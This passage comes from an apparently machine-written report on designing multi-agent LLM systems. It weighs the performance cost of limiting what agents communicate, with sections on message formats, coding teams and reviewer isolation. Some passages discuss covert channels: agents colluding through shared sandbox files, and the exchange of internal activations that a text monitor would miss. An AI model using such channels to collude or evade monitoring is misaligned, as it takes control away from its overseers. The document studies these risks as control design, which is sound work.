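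This suggests that a designer can divide authority without dividing all the knowledge that goes with it. Neither agent could change the tool descriptions, so sharing them would not have let the agents signal each other. Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this correction, so it is unknown how much of the 28-point loss it would recover.

The division also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the records, which was its main purpose. In this design, the policy adviser could only advise. Yang and Shi outlined but did not test a version in which it could veto an order, which would be closer to the accounting controls in Section 7.

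### What fixed formats leave out

A narrow message format may reduce performance by omitting what the receiver needs, even when the format has enough capacity. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, studied agents that each held part of the evidence for a prediction. When the agents reported only their own probability estimates, the group lost essential information, and the theoretical loss closely matched the measured drop in performance.

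For example, suppose one program writes dates with either the day or the month first, and another program reads them in one of those two orders. A change that connects the programs is faulty if the orders differ. Agent A knows which order the first program uses, and agent B knows which order the second uses. If both orders are equally common, each agent can only report a 50% chance of a fault, whichever order it sees, and the company learns nothing by combining the reports. If each agent instead reports the order it saw, the company can determine whether the change is faulty from two bits, one from each agent. A whole-number percentage has room for more information, log₂(101) ≈ 6.7 bits, but it is useless here.

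The designer therefore has to know in advance which facts will matter. Chu and Shen found that letting one agent ask first improved predictions when the relevant evidence depended on a question only that agent knew. A compact message designed for the task could sometimes do as well without the exchange. They also found that agents may send the wrong evidence, or misuse what they receive, even when the format is adequate.

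*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) argues that fixed protocols are too rigid for the variety of situations agents will meet in open-ended work. CaMeL, for instance, solved far fewer ordinary tasks than an undefended agent.

Agents could send some useful messages by filling in a form. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), removing communication reduced coordination more than any other change the researchers made. About 41% of one Gemini model's messages assigned actions to teammates, 39% proposed a common target and 36% dealt with timing. A form with fields for an agent, an action, a target and a time could carry many of these messages, but not an explanation of an unexpected problem.

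A fixed format may also interfere with reasoning. A language model produces text in order, and it can often reach a better answer if it first works through the problem in writing. A form that begins with the verdict makes the reviewer decide before it has worked through the problem. The company can avoid this by having the reviewer first write out its reasoning in a log that the author cannot read, as in Section 5.

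### Sharing internal states instead of text

Developers who care only about performance may prefer channels that carry more information between agents. The *Nature Machine Intelligence* study suggests that models could share their internal activations, the numbers they compute while processing text. This might avoid some of the delay and expense of putting reasoning into words for another model to read, but the study did not test it.

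Suppose a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000. One token can carry at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. If the model sends an internal state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each, the message has room for 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much. The usable capacity is probably far lower, because small differences in many of the numbers would not affect the receiving model. Even so, it would be very hard to list every possible message, which a designer can do for a form.

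A monitor that reads text would also miss any exchange of internal states. It would need tools for interpreting the models' internal activity, which Section 2 described as promising but limited. If sharing internal states comes to take much less time or computing than sharing text, companies that want readable messages will have to accept slower systems or use more computing.

### Building one program together

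Work on a single program is hard to divide because a change in one part can break another. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that leading coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they share work in pairs. Those agents could communicate, so an open channel alone does not prevent the loss.

Anthropic saw something similar when teams of 10 to 80 agents each had 12 hours to build a computer game, using a forum and a shared code repository. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of conflicting changes, then abandoned many of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still merged most of their changes. All the games were poor, whichever approach the agents took.

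A middle course is to let agents gather information separately and have one agent write the code. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents recreate programs from the documentation and a working copy, without the source code. A lead agent assigned tasks to workers and received their reports. In the main experiments, the workers could not message each other and saw only their own tasks.

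These teams did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. The most efficient lead agent used workers only to explore the program and plan, then wrote and checked the code itself. It did as well as a lead that delegated every stage, at half the cost. Adding workers to write code split the code into more files for the lead to combine, and adding more than four brought little improvement.

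The gains therefore did not depend on free conversation among the workers. But the workers shared a sandbox, so they could have communicated through its files. To prevent collusion, a company would have to give each worker a separate copy of the sandbox, which should hinder exploring a program less than writing one.

A fixed plan cannot fully replace communication either. In *AgentWorld* (2026), agents that could not communicate did slightly worse when people gave them a shared plan in advance than when they had no plan. Agents with a plan kept to their assigned steps even while waiting for something a teammate had not finished, whereas agents without one responded to what they saw.

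*Ask on Demand* (2026) offers a compromise in which agents work separately but can request help from another agent's records. A small trained model approves a request if the help seems worth the cost. On two benchmarks, this approach outperformed fully independent agents and used less computing than earlier methods of sharing information. The approval step is meant to save money, but a company could also use it to limit and record what passes between agents.

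### Where isolation is worth its price

Review is one of the best uses of isolation, because reviewers can reach their verdicts separately and conversation may make them less reliable. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models in conversation reach almost complete agreement and correct very few errors, partly because they write persuasive arguments for whatever the first speakers said. Smaller models stayed more independent.

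Isolation does not remove the mistakes that all the reviewers make. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that any method that selects one model's answer can be right at most 1 − β of the time, where β is how often every model is wrong on the same question. In the test of Colombian law from Section 7, β was 1.6%, so the ceiling was 98.4%. Majority voting fell far short of that, so a better way of choosing between separate answers could be much more accurate. Chen also shows that the average correlation between pairs of models does not determine β, so a company should measure how often all its reviewers miss the same flaw.

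The table compares the main kinds of work and suggests a limited form of sharing for each.

| Kind of work | Likely loss from isolation | What the designer could still share |
|---|---|---|
| Searching separate places | Small | Assigned areas, fixed before the search |
| Independent review | Small, possibly a gain | Verdicts, after every reviewer has voted |
| Search that builds on earlier finds | Large if agents have enough budget and can check progress | Partial results that software has tested |
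| Decisions based on scattered facts | Large | All the facts, given to one agent |
| Writing parts of one program | Large | Reports to a single agent that combines the work |

In the code review example, the company could let several authors share a workspace while they write a change, and isolate the reviewers from the authors and from each other. The authors could still agree among themselves to skip the security check, but they would need the reviewers' approval to get the change into the product. They would mainly lose the reviewers' advice on how to fix a rejected change. The company could replace part of that advice by sending the authors the results of automated tests, which no reviewer can alter.
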